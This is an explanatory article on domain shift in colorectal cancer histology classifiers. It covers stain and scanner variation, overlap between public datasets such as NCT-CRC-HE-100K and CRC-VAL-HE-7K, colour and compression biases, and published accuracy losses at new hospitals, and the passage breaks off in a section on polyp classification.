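# How well colorectal cancer image classifiers work across hospitals and scanners

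## What does a colorectal tissue classifier do, and what differs between hospitals?

A colorectal tissue classifier is a program that assigns a microscope image of tissue from the colon or rectum to a category. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, examine thin stained slices on glass slides, and many hospitals now scan those slides. A scan of an entire slide, called a whole-slide image, can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side and take up over 10 gigabytes, according to *Decoding (digital) histopathology*, a guide to the field for computer scientists (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Programs therefore cut the image into small squares, called patches, and process them separately.

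Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples collected at particular sites. A site here means a hospital or laboratory together with its patients, tissue handling, staining, scanner and image processing. A network trained at one site often makes more errors on slides from another.

### Two tasks

The simpler task is to name the tissue in a patch, which a person can check by looking at it. Kather, Krisam and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting survival from colorectal cancer histology slides using deep learning*, outlined regions of uniform tissue on 86 slides and cut 100,000 patches from them, each 224 by 224 pixels and covering a square of tissue 112 micrometres (µm) wide. The nine classes were fat, background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal colon lining, stroma (the connective tissue around a tumour), and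 tumour.

The other task is to predict a property of the whole tumour from many patches. Each tumour has a label, but nobody marks which patches justify it. The best-studied property is microsatellite instability (MSI), a defect in DNA repair that lets errors pile up in repetitive stretches of the genome. Patients with MSI tumours can benefit from immunotherapy, and MSI can be a sign of Lynch syndrome, an inherited cancer risk. Laboratories normally detect MSI with a genetic test or with antibodies against the repair proteins, but the defect also tends to leave visible traces, such as pools of mucus and many lymphocytes among the tumour cells. *Transformer-based biomarker prediction from colorectal cancer histology* (Wagner, Reisenbüchler and colleagues, 2023) describes an MSI classifier trained and tested on more than 13,000 patients from 16 patient groups, in which 12.9% of tumours on average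 had MSI.

### From a patch to a prediction

A colour patch of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional network passes small filters over this grid. Each filter is an array of weights, often 3 by 3 pixels; at every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies filters to those maps. Early layers pick up edges and colour contrasts, later ones larger structures such as a gland ringed by nuclei. The last layer gives one score *s* per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

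*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights in small steps so that the probabilities move towards the correct labels. Kather and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. They replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network on tissue images.

Training treats the shape of a cell and the colour of the dye the same way. Both are patterns in the pixel values, and the classifier learns whichever patterns lower its error. Kather and colleagues found early on that subtle differences in the reds and blues of their images biased the classification, so they recoloured every image to a common standard.

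A pathology foundation model is a larger network that its developers train once on many unlabelled slides. One such model, UNI, was trained on over 100,000 slides, according to Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*. Typically, developers crop or recolour the same patch in two ways and adjust the network until it gives similar outputs for both versions. The finished model turns any patch into a list of numbers called features. Most research groups leave the model unchanged and train only a small classifier on these features.

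That classifier can be a single layer for tissue naming, but for MSI it must first combine the patches. Özkan Vardar and Vardar (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer*, used a foundation model to extract 768 features from each of 192,312 patches from 360 patients. For each patient, they took the mean and the maximum of every feature and fed these 1,536 numbers to a logistic regression. A more common method is attention, in which a small network gives each patch *j* a weight *a*ⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. The tumour's features are then the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*h*ⱼ of the patch features *h*ⱼ, so a few informative patches can outweigh hundreds of patches of muscle. Wagner and colleagues used a transformer, a network that relates every patch to all the others before combining them.

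### From the operating theatre to the pixels

After a surgeon removes a piece of bowel, its cells break down until a preservative reaches them. *Pre-Analytical Variables in Digestive Cancer Pathology*, a study of 72 samples from four organs, found swollen cells and disordered tissue when preservation was delayed by more than 24 hours. It reported 30% degradation at 24 hours for colon and 50% for pancreas. The surgeon's instruments also leave burnt or crushed edges on the tissue.

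Laboratories usually preserve tissue in formalin, a formaldehyde solution that links proteins together and hardens the tissue. The length of this step, called fixation, varies. *Impact of formalin fixation on mismatch repair protein evaluation by immunohistochemistry*, which used colorectal cancers, treated 24 to 48 hours as standard, less than 20 as too short and more than 90 as too long. Fixing tissue too briefly distorts its cells. Formalin also shrinks tissue. In rectal specimens, *Distal resection margins before and after fixation* found that the margin beyond the tumour shortened by about 13% on average, and it cites earlier work that found much larger losses. If shrinkage differs between laboratories, the size and spacing of structures in the image may differ too.

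A pathologist then selects the pieces to examine, and technicians soak them in alcohol, xylene and finally paraffin wax, which sets into a block. The position of the piece in the block determines which plane of the tissue the image shows. The tubular glands of the colon appear as rings if the blade cuts across them and as long channels if it cuts along them.

Slices are usually 2 to 5 µm thick. In a thick slice, nuclei overlap and the colours look darker, while a very thin slice is pale and may lose structure. *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features* attributes variation in thickness to the technician's skill, the consistency of the tissue, the blade, and the calibration and wear of the cutting machine. Laboratories also choose different settings. Folds in the slice appear as dark bands and can cause the scanner to lose focus.

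The slice is nearly transparent until a technician or a machine stains it, routinely with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin colours nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most other tissue pink. The recipe, concentration, timing and batch of the dyes all affect the colours. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of staining by sending sections from the same blocks of colon, kidney and skin to 66 laboratories in 11 countries and keeping other influences on appearance constant. The colours still differed drastically between laboratories.

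Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2025), in *An international study of stain variability in histopathology*, measured how much stain colour varies between laboratories. They had 247 laboratories stain 4 µm slices of cow intestine, then scanned all the slides on one machine. They measured colour difference in ΔE, where most people notice a value above 2 at a glance. The colour was within 2 of the average for 60% of laboratories, within 5 for 94% and within 10 for all. The roughly 40% that differed noticeably from the average all passed the expert assessment of staining quality, so slides that pathologists consider well stained can still have colours absent from a classifier's training images.

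Staining also varies within one laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes an experiment in which the ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% between slides stained on the same day and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days. Dunn and colleagues cite what seem to be the same figures as variation in scanning, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. In SurGen, a public collection of colorectal slides, Schoenpflug and colleagues measured haematoxylin intensities from 0.57 to 3.10, more than a fivefold range.

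The lab covers the stained slice with glass, sometimes trapping air bubbles, and scans the slide. Scanners differ in optics, sensor and colour processing. Some photograph the slide in tiles and join them, which can leave seams, while others scan in lines, which can leave bands. Scale can also vary at the same magnification setting. In *The PAR dataset*, a collection of prostate slides, three scanners all set to 40× recorded 0.22, 0.25 and 0.26 µm per pixel. These pixel sizes don't depend on the organ. A 224-pixel patch would span 49 µm of tissue on the first scanner and 58 µm on the last, covering about 40% more area.

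The scanner software then compresses the file, usually with a method such as JPEG that discards fine detail. Dunn and colleagues used a JPEG quality of 91; lower settings blur the texture inside nuclei and leave faint square edges. The last step is resizing. Wagner and colleagues cut patches 512 pixels wide at 0.5 µm per pixel, which the pipeline shrinks to 224 pixels before feature extraction. The network input has the same pixel dimensions as in Kather and colleagues' work, but it covers tissue 256 µm across instead of 112, so a nucleus 8 µm wide spans 7 pixels instead of 16. A classifier built for one scale can fail on the other, even on the same slide.

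Many of these steps change together between hospitals. In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) had two slides from each of 2,875 patients with colorectal cancer. One was a 4 µm slice cut, stained and scanned in the UK, and the other was a 5 µm slice stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. Each patient's two slides therefore differ in thickness, stain and scanner, while the five scans of the Norwegian slide differ only in the scanning.

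### Three forms of domain shift

Let *X* be an image and *Y* its label. Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, define a domain as the joint distribution P(*X*,*Y*), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. Domain shift means that this distribution differs between the training data and the data on which someone uses the model. The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

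P(*X*,*Y*) = P(*Y*|*X*) P(*X*) = P(*X*|*Y*) P(*Y*)

Each factor can change.

**Changed image appearance** is a change in P(*X*), known as covariate shift. The five Norwegian scans are a clean example because only the pixels differ, while the tissue and the patient's outcome stay the same. This shift can cause errors because training constrains a network only around the images it contains, so the output for unfamiliar colours or textures is largely arbitrary. A classifier that had the correct P(*Y*|*X*) for every possible image would not have this problem. The change may also affect only one class. For example, if a hospital treats more advanced disease, its tumour cells may look different while its muscle does not. Jahanifar and colleagues count this as a separate type, class-conditional shift.

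**Changed class frequencies** are a change in P(*Y*), or prior shift. They affect the share of flagged tumours that have MSI, even when the classifier and the appearance of each class stay the same. A meta-analysis of 30 studies, cited in the review *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, found that slide-based classifiers detect 90% of MSI tumours and correctly rule out MSI in 86% of the others. If 12.9% of tumours have MSI, the average in Wagner and colleagues' data, such a classifier flags 116 of every 1,000 tumours correctly and 122 wrongly, so about half of the flagged tumours have MSI. At a hospital where only 5% have MSI, it flags 45 correctly and 133 wrongly, so a quarter do.

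**A changed relation between image and label** is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), also called posterior shift. It can occur when two laboratories follow different annotation rules. One may call a patch tumour if it contains any tumour cells, the other only if they fill most of it. MSI labels have the same problem. Wagner and colleagues pooled patients with genetic tests and patients with antibody tests, although the two tests agree only about 92% of the time. In Özkan Vardar and Vardar's data, a tumour is positive if it is unstable "or highly mutated". The same slide can therefore be correctly labelled positive at one site and negative at another, and adjusting its colours will not resolve the difference.

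The forms overlap because, by Bayes' rule, a change in class frequencies also changes P(*Y*|*X*) for ambiguous images, even if everyone labels by the same rules. The scheme is most useful for working out what a given remedy could fix.

### Three measures of performance

In a hypothetical example, a classifier scores ten tumours, two with MSI and eight stable. The MSI tumours get 0.70 and 0.20. One stable tumour gets 0.40, and the other seven get 0.10 each.

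AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A classifier that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. Here, two MSI tumours and eight negative cases make 16 pairs. The first MSI tumour scores above all eight negatives and the second scores above seven, so the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94.

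Calculating balanced accuracy requires turning the classifier's scores into labels. If scores above 0.5 count as positive, the classifier gets one of two MSI tumours right (50%) and all eight stable ones (100%), so its balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 75%. Its plain accuracy would be 90%, which makes it look better than it is, because a program that labelled every tumour stable would reach 80% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. With nine tissue classes, balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages correct in each of the nine.

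Calibration measures how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 2.0 and there are two MSI tumours, so the predictions are right on average. With more patients, one can also check whether about 30% of the tumours that score near 0.3 have MSI. A common summary is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. After a correction step, Özkan Vardar and Vardar obtained a slope of 1.037 on held-out patients from the same data collection.

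Now suppose a new scanner halves every score. The tumours stay in the same order, so the AUROC remains 0.94. But no score exceeds 0.5, so the classifier misses both MSI tumours and balanced accuracy falls to 50%. The scores add up to an expected count of one MSI tumour, when there are two. Lowering the threshold to, say, 0.25 would bring balanced accuracy back to 75%, but choosing that threshold requires labelled cases from the new site.

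## Which colorectal datasets come from different sites?

Research on colorectal tissue classifiers relies on a few public image collections. Researchers treat some of them as independent even though they come partly from the same hospital, so a classifier can do well on a second dataset without being tested on images from a new site. The table lists the main collections, with a dash where a detail is missing.

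| Set | Source | Patients or slides | Scanner | Patch size | Classes | Colour processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kather 2016 | Mannheim | 10 slides, 5,000 patches | Aperio ScanScope | 150 px (74 µm) | 8 tissues | – |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | Heidelberg and Mannheim | 86 slides, 100,000 patches | – | 224 px (112 µm) | 9 tissues | Macenko normalisation |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K-NONORM | same slides | 86 slides, 100,000 patches | – | 224 px (112 µm) | 9 tissues | none |
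| CRC-VAL-HE-7K | Heidelberg | 50 patients, 7,180 patches | – | 224 px (112 µm) | 9 tissues | Macenko normalisation |
| CRC-TP | Coventry, England | 20 slides, 280,000 patches | – | 150 px | 7 tissues | – |
| TCGA-COAD and TCGA-READ | many hospitals and tissue banks | about 600 patients | Aperio | whole slides | genetic results per tumour | none |
| SurGen | Scotland | 843 patients, 1,020 slides | Zeiss Axio Scan.Z1 | whole slides | genetic results per tumour | none |

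The oldest set, often called Kather 2016, is recorded online as *Collection of textures in colorectal cancer histology* (2016). It holds 5,000 patches and ten larger images of 5,000 by 5,000 pixels that each contain several tissues. All of it comes from the pathology archive of the University Medical Center Mannheim in Germany. The patches were cut by hand from only ten slides, according to *A neural pathomics framework for classifying colorectal cancer histopathology images*, so the set covers very little of the variation between patients.

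NCT-CRC-HE-100K is the published form of the 100,000 patches that Kather and colleagues used in 2019. Its record, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* (2018), lists its sources as the tissue bank of the National Center for Tumor Diseases (NCT) in Heidelberg and the same Mannheim archive. Some of the tumour tissue comes from liver metastases. The dataset also includes normal tissue from stomach operations to make the normal classes more varied, so a few patches contain no bowel tissue.

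Each file name consists of a class abbreviation and an eight-letter code, such as TUM-AAPIVHNA, which doesn't identify the slide or the hospital. The dataset includes patches from both Heidelberg and Mannheim, but users can't separate them to train on one site and test on the other.

The NONORM version uses the same raw slides without the colour correction. A program chose the patches at random each time, so the two versions don't match patch for patch. The test set, CRC-VAL-HE-7K, has no uncorrected version, so training on NONORM and testing on CRC-VAL-HE-7K changes both the colour processing and the patients.

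The last two collections in the table, TCGA and SurGen, suit the prediction of MSI and other tumour properties. TCGA stands for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a US programme that collected tumours and their genetic data; COAD and READ are its colon and rectum parts. Each patient identifier includes a code for the institution that supplied the tissue, so researchers can hold out entire hospitals, though many don't. For example, *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a random split of the patients behind 625 TCGA slides, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. Such a split puts patients from the larger contributing hospitals in both sets, which makes it an internal test even though the data come from many sites. SurGen includes MSI status and doesn't overlap with TCGA, so it can serve as an external test for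 an MSI classifier trained on TCGA. Neither collection has tissue labels for individual patches.

### Matching the labels

Tissue datasets rarely use the same list of classes, so testing a classifier across two of them requires matching the classes in one to those in the other. CRC-TP and NCT-CRC-HE-100K share six classes. The classes in Kather 2016 correspond less closely to those in the other two datasets.

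| NCT-CRC-HE-100K | CRC-TP | Kather 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| tumour | tumour | tumour epithelium |
| stroma | stroma | simple stroma |
| smooth muscle | muscle | simple stroma |
| debris | debris | debris |
| lymphocytes | inflammatory | immune cells |
| normal colon lining | benign | normal glands |
| mucus | – | debris |
| fat | – | fat |
| background | – | background |
| – | complex stroma | complex stroma |

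Kather 2016 puts smooth muscle in its simple stroma class and mucus in its debris class. A classifier trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K can still be scored on Kather 2016 if the researcher merges the finer classes after prediction. A classifier trained on Kather 2016 can't be scored on NCT-CRC-HE-100K in the same way, because it has no output for muscle.

With CRC-TP, researchers usually drop the classes found in only one dataset, which removes fat, background and mucus from one and complex stroma from the other. Complex stroma is connective tissue with scattered tumour cells or a few immune cells. These patches fall between the stroma, tumour and lymphocyte classes and would be common in hospital use, so the six-class test is easier than the real task. Matched classes may also follow different annotation rules. For example, "inflammatory" could include immune cells other than lymphocytes.

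A classifier trained on all nine NCT classes can also give an answer that doesn't exist in CRC-TP. Suppose it assigns a debris patch a probability of 0.45 for mucus, 0.40 for debris and 0.15 for tumour. Scored as it stands, the prediction is mucus, an error. The alternative is to restrict the output to the set *S* of shared classes and rescale:

*p*′ₖ = *p*ₖ / Σⱼ∈*S* *p*ⱼ

The probability of debris becomes 0.40/0.55, or 0.73, and the same patch now counts as correct. Both rules are defensible, but accuracies under different rules aren't comparable. Six-class and nine-class results aren't comparable either, since random guessing is right 17% of the time on average with six classes and 11% with nine.

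Patch sizes also need to match. A patch of 224 pixels at 0.5 µm per pixel covers about 2.3 times as much tissue as one of 150 pixels at nearly the same resolution. Enlarging the smaller patch to 224 pixels makes every nucleus about 50% wider, while cropping the larger patch to 150 pixels keeps the scale but discards surrounding tissue. If a researcher doesn't account for this difference, some of the accuracy lost between two hospitals will come from the resizing.

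### The most used pair shares a tissue bank

Most studies that train on NCT-CRC-HE-100K test on CRC-VAL-HE-7K. The two sets have no patients in common, so the test is stricter than a random split of patches. However, *100,000 histological images of human colorectal cancer and healthy tissue* attributes all the tissue in CRC-VAL-HE-7K to the NCT tissue bank in Heidelberg, which also supplied training slides. The test can therefore show whether a classifier works on new patients, but not whether it works at a new site.

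Papers often don't make clear whether a dataset comes from a different site. *An improved multi-scale gradient generative adversarial network for enhancing classification* calls CRC-VAL-HE-7K an external validation set, which many readers will take to mean that it comes from another hospital. The same paper says the patches come from 25 whole-slide images, whereas *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* gives 50 images and the data record gives 50 patients. Even with 50 patients, each contributes 144 patches on average, and patches from one patient resemble each other. An accuracy measured on the 7,180 patches is therefore much less certain than it would be if the patches were independent.

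Kather 2016 isn't a clean external test for a classifier trained on NCT-CRC-HE-100K either, because both datasets came from the Mannheim archive. The records don't rule out shared patients. Training on Kather 2016 and testing on CRC-VAL-HE-7K changes the institution from Mannheim to Heidelberg. Training on NCT-CRC-HE-100K and testing on CRC-TP moves from Germany to England, and has become a common way to measure how much accuracy a classifier loses between sites.

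### How far colour alone gets

High scores on CRC-VAL-HE-7K don't prove that a classifier recognises cells and glands, which makes the shared tissue bank matter more. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, trained classifiers on inputs that contain no shape information. They reduced every patch to three numbers, its mean red, green and blue values, and trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on NCT-CRC-HE-100K. It classified 53.8% of the CRC-VAL-HE-7K patches correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

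They then gave the random forest a colour histogram, and accuracy rose to 82.2%. For each of the three colours, the histogram divides the brightness range from 0 to 255 into 16 intervals and counts the pixels in each, which yields 48 numbers per patch. These numbers don't depend on where the pixels are in the patch.

For comparison, they trained EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network that is small by current standards, with about 4 million weights. It started from weights learned on ImageNet photographs and reached 97.7%, more than any earlier model in their comparison, including much larger ones pretrained on pathology images.

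| Class | Mean colour (% correct) | Colour histogram (% correct) | EfficientNet-B0 (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 75.2 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| Background | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Debris | 68.7 | 57.5 | 98.2 |
| Lymphocytes | 33.6 | 90.2 | 99.7 |
| Mucus | 44.1 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Smooth muscle | 33.8 | 55.2 | 99.2 |
| Normal colon lining | 30.5 | 60.5 | 97.6 |
| Stroma | 20.7 | 46.1 | 80.8 |
| Tumour | 48.6 | 89.5 | 97.5 |
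| **Accuracy** | **53.8** | **82.2** | **97.7** |
| **Balanced accuracy** | **50.5** | **76.2** | **96.8** |

Plain accuracy is higher than balanced accuracy in every column partly because stroma, the hardest class, makes up only 6% of the test patches (versus 10% of the training patches).

H&E staining is meant to give different tissues different colours, so a colour-only classifier would probably beat guessing on any well-prepared set of slides. A patch packed with lymphocytes is purple because it is full of nuclei, and fat is pale because processing dissolves the lipid and leaves empty cells. Ignatov and Malivenko treat the colour signature as a bias in the dataset and write that one might expect the mean colours of the classes to be indistinguishable, but that expectation is too strict.

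Colour alone still gets 82% right, so a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that a network has learned tissue structure. The colour rule carries over from one set to the other only because their colours are similar. A stronger eosin at another laboratory would shift every histogram, and the test doesn't show what would happen then.

### Compression and clipped colours

Ignatov and Malivenko also found traces of image processing that differ by class. The patches are TIFF files, which can store images without loss, but they show the checkerboard pattern of earlier JPEG compression. From this pattern, they estimated a JPEG quality between 30 and 60 for many fat and background patches and above 70 for debris and normal lining, though quality also varied within classes. A few small filters can detect such a pattern, so a network could learn to associate strong compression with fat.

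The other fault is clipping, which happens because an 8-bit image can't store a value above 255. Colour normalisation multiplies and shifts pixel values, and if it raises the blue values of two neighbouring pixels to 265 and 290, the saved file contains 255 for both and the contrast between them is lost. Ignatov and Malivenko found that most background patches were so distorted that they no longer looked like anything biological, and that almost half of the debris patches in CRC-VAL-HE-7K had an unnatural blue tint. Clipping may be why debris is the only class in the table on which the histogram did worse than the mean colour. It puts many pixels in the histogram's top blue interval, and a random forest trained on few such patches would misclassify them.

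They compressed the test images further and shifted their hues to see whether trained networks depend on these details. At a JPEG quality of 20, DeepCMorph, a network with 87 million weights pretrained to recognise cell types, fell from 97.0% to 88.1%. EfficientNet-B0 fell less, from 97.7% to 96.0%. With the larger of two hue shifts, DeepCMorph lost 4 to 6 percentage points and EfficientNet-B0 lost 1 to 2.

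Ignatov and Malivenko conclude that large networks learn low-level image properties that small ones don't, but their experiment doesn't isolate size. They trained EfficientNet-B0 with added noise, blur and colour changes, which would make any network less sensitive to compression and hue, and DeepCMorph had a different training history. They also report that a slightly larger EfficientNet overfitted. CRC-VAL-HE-7K was the only held-out set in that comparison, so if they chose EfficientNet-B0 by its score on it, 97.7% is somewhat optimistic.

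### Can better colour correction repair the set?

Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, measured these faults and tested whether another colour correction would remove them. They sampled 13,500 patches, keeping the class proportions of the full set, and applied six normalisation methods to the NONORM version. Four methods (Ruifrok, Reinhard, Macenko and Vahadane) recolour each patch to match a reference patch, and two (StainNet and StainGAN) are neural networks that learn the recolouring. They added a greyscale version for comparison.

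A logistic regression trained on 40 numbers describing each patch's colours identified the tissue correctly in 82.3% of uncorrected patches, almost the same as Ignatov and Malivenko's histogram. After normalisation, its accuracy ranged from 77.3% (Reinhard) to 81.3% (Ruifrok), and only the drop for Reinhard was statistically significant. It still reached 60.4% on greyscale patches, where the 40 numbers describe only brightness. Fat and background remained easy to tell from everything else whatever the method, which fits the biological explanation for at least part of the colour signature.

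EfficientNet-B0 reached 91.0% accuracy when trained on uncorrected patches, 89.3% to 90.5% after normalisation and 89.5% in greyscale, with no significant differences. Colour alone can give a classifier most of its accuracy on this dataset, but a network can do nearly as well without it, so colour and shape provide largely redundant information here. Two networks with the same score may therefore rely on different features, one on dye colour and the other on shape, and only a test on differently stained slides would reveal the difference.

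These accuracies all come from internal tests. Rodrigues and colleagues split the patches at random, and the 86 slides supplied 13,500 patches, about 157 per slide, so almost every test patch had others from the same slide in the training data. The comparison between colour versions is fair because all versions had this advantage, but it is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on new patients, let alone at a new hospital.

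They measured distortion with BRISQUE, which estimates image quality without a clean original for comparison and gives higher scores to worse images. Background scored worst and differed significantly from all eight other classes. But background patches are nearly empty, and compression blocks are more visible on smooth surfaces. Across the sample, patches with less texture tended to have worse scores (a correlation of −0.50), so part of background's high score may reflect its emptiness rather than heavier compression.

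Rodrigues and colleagues also traced the blue tint in debris patches. They divided the mean blue of each patch by the sum of its mean red and green. In the published NCT-CRC-HE-100K, 2.3% of debris patches had a ratio of at least 0.8, against 0.28% of all patches. They chose 0.8 because it lies far out in the tail of the debris distribution, so the 2.3% doesn't estimate how many patches are faulty. When they ran Macenko's method afresh on the uncorrected images, no debris patch reached 0.8. The fault therefore seems to come from the settings or the reference image that the dataset's creators used, not from the method itself.

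In a last experiment, Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether compression could explain why some classes are so easy to classify. Compression artefacts are abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so they belong mostly to the high spatial frequencies of an image. A classifier trained on BRISQUE-type quality measurements from the published patches reached 55.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.0% when they kept only the high frequencies, but was 56.7% when they kept only the low ones. They conclude that artefacts are not the main source of class information.

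That is partly reasonable, but 40% is still far above the 11% expected from guessing, and fine detail also includes real structure such as the edges of nuclei. The classifier also used only quality measurements, so the experiment doesn't show what a network given the whole image would use.

### How different are the two sets?

If CRC-VAL-HE-7K came from a new site, its images should look different from those of NCT-CRC-HE-100K. Two recent papers examined this and seem to disagree.

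Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Data Gap*, planned to test their image generator, which learns how one collection differs from another, with NCT-CRC-HE-100K as the source and CRC-VAL-HE-7K as the target. Before training it, they checked whether a classifier could tell which set a patch came from, requiring a balanced accuracy of at least 70%. In three runs it reached 59.0%, 58.2% and 57.0%, where guessing gives 50%. They abandoned the experiment because the sets were too similar.

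In *Persistent Homology and Gabor Features Reveal Inconsistencies Between Widely Used Colorectal Cancer*, Brito-Pacheco, Ibadulla and colleagues (2026) used persistent homology and Gabor filters to compare the two sets, and found that their features have rather different distributions. Persistent homology tracks how connected regions and holes appear and merge as a brightness threshold moves through the image, which captures features such as the open centres of glands. Gabor filters respond to stripes of a particular width and direction.

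In their abstract, they report much more overlap between tissue classes in CRC-VAL-HE-7K than in NCT-CRC-HE-100K, but conclude that the classes are easier to separate in CRC-VAL-HE-7K. More overlap makes classes harder to separate, so one of these claims must be wrong. The abstract is therefore evidence that the two datasets differ, but it doesn't establish which one has more overlap.

Both findings can be true. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the set a patch came from can be identified from that patch alone, while Brito-Pacheco and colleagues compared thousands of patches at once, which makes small differences between sets obvious.

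A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose the sets differ in one feature, which follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both, and the means are *d* standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier puts its threshold halfway between the means and reaches a balanced accuracy of Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A balanced accuracy of 58% corresponds to *d* = 0.4. At that distance, the distributions overlap so much that most patches could belong to either set. Yet with 100,000 patches in one set and 7,180 in the other, the standard error of the difference between the means would be only 0.012 standard deviations if the patches were independent, so a difference of 0.4 would be more than 30 standard errors from zero.

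But patches from one patient aren't independent. In the extreme case where all patches from a patient have the same value, the effective sample sizes are about 86 and 50. The standard error becomes √(1/86 + 1/50), or 0.18, and the same difference is just over two standard errors. Two groups of patients from a single hospital could differ that much by chance, so a clear difference between the patches doesn't prove that the sites differ.

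A classifier's balanced accuracy gives only a lower limit on how different two sets are, since another classifier with better features might separate them more easily. Jiang and colleagues measured 57% to 59%, which shows that their image features carry little information about which set an image came from. Other features, such as stripes and holes, might carry more.

A difference may also be confined to one class and barely affect the overall figure. About half of the debris patches in CRC-VAL-HE-7K have the blue tint, but debris makes up less than 5% of that set. Even if no training patch had the tint and a classifier used it perfectly to tell the two sets apart, balanced accuracy would rise from 50% to only about 51%.

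The remaining difference may come from the patients, the colour processing, or the Mannheim slides, which only NCT-CRC-HE-100K contains. Publishing the hospital of origin for each training patch would let researchers check the effect of the Mannheim slides by comparing CRC-VAL-HE-7K with the Heidelberg patches alone.

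## How much accuracy is lost at a new hospital?

Published losses range from none to more than 40 percentage points. Part of this spread arises because the test at the new hospital often differed from the internal test in its classes, accuracy measure or case difficulty. The most detailed comparisons date from 2017 to 2020. They used networks that are now outdated, so their exact scores don't represent current classifiers, but they show how large a loss can be and what can inflate or hide it.

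### A Dutch network on German patches

Ciompi, Geessink and colleagues (2017), in *The Importance of Stain Normalization in Colorectal Tissue Classification with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on slides from 74 Dutch patients with rectal cancer, one slide per patient. One laboratory stained all the slides. An expert outlined nine kinds of tissue, and a pathologist checked the outlines. In five-fold cross-validation, with no patient in both the training and the test group, the network correctly labelled 93.8% of the pixels in the outlined regions. It correctly classified only 50.96% of the patches in Kather 2016, which come from ten slides in Mannheim.

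They then repeated the test with stain normalisation, which here meant recolouring images to match one of the Dutch slides.

| | Mannheim patches as supplied | Mannheim patches normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original Dutch slides | 50.96% | 75.55% |
| Trained on normalised Dutch slides | 45.65% | 79.66% |

Normalising only the test patches recovered almost 25 points of accuracy. The network, the patients and the labels stayed the same, so colour must account for a large part of the loss. Normalising only the training slides lowered accuracy, because the network then learned from an even narrower range of colours and the Mannheim patches fell further outside it. With both sets normalised, accuracy was still 14 points below the Dutch result.

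The full 43-point fall isn't purely an effect of the new site, because the task changed too. The Dutch and German class lists differ, so Ciompi and colleagues merged them into six classes:

| Mannheim classes | Dutch classes |
|---|---|
| tumour epithelium | tumour |
| simple stroma, complex stroma | stroma, muscle |
| immune cells | lymphocytes |
| debris and mucus | necrosis, blood, mucus |
| normal glands | healthy epithelium |
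| fat | fat |

The Mannheim background patches have no Dutch counterpart. Merging muscle and stroma makes the test easier, because confusing the two no longer counts as an error, so the true loss could be larger than 43 points. Complex stroma makes the test harder, because a network that answers "tumour" or "lymphocytes" for these mixed patches is marked wrong. They make up one in seven of the patches left after background is excluded, so they can explain at most 14 points of the loss.

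The two results were also measured differently. The Dutch figure is calculated over pixels, so tissues with large outlined regions dominate it, whereas the Mannheim set has 625 patches of every class. The Mannheim set also includes only ten patients, so one or two unusual slides could shift the result by several points.

Therrien and Doyle (2018), in *Role of training data variability on classifier performance and generalizability*, avoided some of these problems by keeping the test set fixed. They took colorectal patches from a local clinic and two public collections, trained classifiers on one or both of two sources, and tested them on the third. Their convolutional network reached 56% accuracy when trained on one source, 67% with the other and 70% with both. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reached 50% to 59% with one source and 61% with both.

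Both single-source networks classified the same patches, so an easier test set can't explain the 11-point gap between them. The choice of training hospital mattered more here than adding a second hospital, which gained only 3 points over the better single source. Even that gain may come from more training images rather than more variety, since pooling two sources usually adds images.

### Polyps from 24 institutions

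Polyps are growths on the bowel lining, and some types can turn into cancer. Wei, Suriawinata and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Deep Neural Network for Automated Classification of Colorectal Polyps*, trained a classifier for the four most common polyp types on 326 slides from Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. Its accuracy was 93.5% on 157 other slides from Dartmouth and 87.0% on 238 slides from 24 institutions in 13 US states.

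The loss looks small partly because the reported accuracy is an average of four scores, one for each polyp type against the other three. If the network mistakes a tubular adenoma for a villous one, it is marked wrong for those two types but right for the other two, so each mistake counts as only half an error. The detailed results allow two stricter measures. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates for each type.

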